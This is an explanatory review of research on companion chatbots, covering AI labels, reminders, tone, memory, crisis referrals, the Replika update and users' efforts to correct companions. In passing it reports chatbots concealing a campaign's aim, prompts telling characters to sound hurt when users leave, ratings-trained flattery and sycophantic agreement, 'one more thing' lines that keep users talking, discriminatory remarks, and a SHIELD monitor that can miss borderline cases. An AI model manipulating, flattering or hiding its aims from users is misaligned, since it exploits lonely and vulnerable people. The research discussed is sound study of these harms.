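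A label can reduce a chatbot's influence if it tells people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Their views shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. In every group, 98–99% recognised that they were talking to an AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

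A companion app could show users the line in its system prompt that tells a character to sound hurt when the user leaves. But this is possible only if someone wrote the aim down. If a model has learned from ratings to flatter people, there is no instruction to quote, and the company can offer only a general warning about flattery, like those Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

Reminders might also do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could increase distress in people who are already isolated. They told The Independent that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. A reminder could encourage these users to disclose more and become more attached. The argument is plausible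 but untested. According to Michigan State University (2026), the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

### Breaks, tone and memory

No study seems to have directly tested break reminders in companion chatbots. The case for them rests on findings such as those from a trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people who used a chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes, and reducing it might not help. The chatbot's replies can also undo a reminder. If a reminder prompts a user to say goodbye and the chatbot answers that it has "one more thing" to say, the user may well stay.

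The evidence is better for a less personal tone. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people were less attached to the reserved versions of a chatbot than to the warm ones, but considered them just as helpful. However, a reserved tone did not make people guarded, so a company that made its chatbot more formal would still be collecting personal information. Across all versions, people rated their comfort in sharing such information at an average of 68 out of 100, far above their scores for the other signs of attachment, which averaged between 42 and 50.

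A flatter voice is not necessarily safer either. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, both voice versions were associated with less emotional dependence than text, and the expressive voice was associated with slightly less than the neutral one. However, that analysis adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, which the voice itself may have affected, so the result is less reliable than a simple comparison between randomly assigned groups.

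Limiting memory would probably do less to prevent attachment, because memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Limiting it might also make a chatbot less appealing. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot that presented itself as familiar with one that presented itself as a stranger. Among people whose first conversation was about facts, the wish to continue was stronger with the familiar chatbot (5.5 against 4.4). When the conversation turned to feelings, people wrote longer replies to the stranger chatbot (86 words against 73), though that difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for limiting memory is that a model can single out a user, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did, only if it has information about her.

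### Referring users to people

Chatbots now reliably recommend human help to someone in crisis, but many stop if the person declines. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined recommendations of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

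The chatbots recommended help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted after refusals. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

Persistence alone isn't a good measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models asked in nearly every reply during the refusals but rarely recommended outside help. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which works against the purpose of a referral. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them, a question that suicide-prevention training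 for laypeople emphasises.

The researchers tested the models without system prompts, so companion apps may behave differently. A real person might also explain a refusal or change their mind. Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

Referrals can also feel like rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who found scripted disclaimers and crisis messages unsettling, and some who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". Shi adds that advice to call a friend can seem hollow to someone who turned to the chatbot because no friend was available. Neither paper measures how often this happens. Their accounts are a reason to word referrals carefully and keep the conversation open, but not to stop making referrals.

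A company could also try to intervene before a crisis. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) introduces SHIELD, a second language model that monitors a companion's conversations for risky emotional patterns. Such a monitor could miss borderline cases, as the screening in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

### What happened when Replika changed

A protective change can hurt users who are already attached to their chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had reciprocated users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

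De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and negative posts from 23 to 141. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether. Negative posts did not rise similarly at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

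People who post in such communities are probably more attached than the average user, and upset users had more reason to post. Still, the reaction was strong enough that in March Replika let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

The loss probably involved more than sex. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that under 8% of posts about relationships were mainly about sexual role-play, while companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. The figure for sexual role-play may be low because some users avoid discussing sex in public. But a user who thought of Replika as her partner could feel that the new reply was her partner rejecting her.

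De Freitas and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 320 and 302 participants, in which they asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | Companion becomes cold | 51 |
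| First | Companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can love hundreds of other users at once | 40 |

An option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but did not eliminate it. The same option increased mourning when the companion had not changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Even an update that only improved the companion's language caused a little mourning. People were reacting to a brief description, so these results are only a rough guide to how they would respond to a real update.

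The results complicate the case for a less personal tone, because participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a reserved chatbot from the first day. If a company made an existing companion equally reserved overnight, its users would be close to the "cold" condition in the table. It would be safer to start new users on the reserved version and change existing companions gradually, with notice and an explanation. Character.AI gave minors about a month's notice before it ended their open-ended chats, though no study has shown whether notice reduces grief. Letting users return to the old version is suitable only if its behaviour was tolerable. A company that discovers its chatbots are making sexual advances to children has to stop the advances at once and support the users who are upset.

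### How users correct their companions

Some users try to change a companion's behaviour themselves. For *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) started with 77 social media complaints about companions that had made discriminatory remarks, most often about women. They also interviewed 20 experienced users and watched them try to correct their companions.

The users' methods depended partly on how they saw the chatbot. Those who saw it as a machine deleted part of the conversation, asked for a new reply, rewrote the reply or gave it a low rating. Many treated it as a child who had picked up bad habits, and reasoned with it, coaxed it or got angry. Others saw it as an actor stuck in an unpleasant role, and edited the character's description or stepped out of the story with a note in brackets, as people do in online role-play.

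Users said that deleting or regenerating replies worked only briefly. It could also be painful, since erasing an insult might mean erasing months of shared history. One woman asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget months together over something he said in anger. Users thought the effects of patient explanation lasted longer, but arguments could be exhausting. Two people argued with their companions for hours, changed nothing and felt much worse.

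These are users' impressions of short-term success, and explanation may work less well than it seems. One participant said that his companion argued at first but gradually came to agree with him completely. He took this for learning, but a sycophantic model would also come to agree with him, whether or not its later behaviour improved. Another participant found that her companion had become gentler with her but still made discriminatory remarks when she used a new account, so her corrections had apparently affected only the conversations on her original account.

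Users also have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. An insult is obvious, and Fan and colleagues chose people who had publicly complained about one. But someone whose companion always takes her side in a quarrel may see nothing to correct, and may rate its replies highly.
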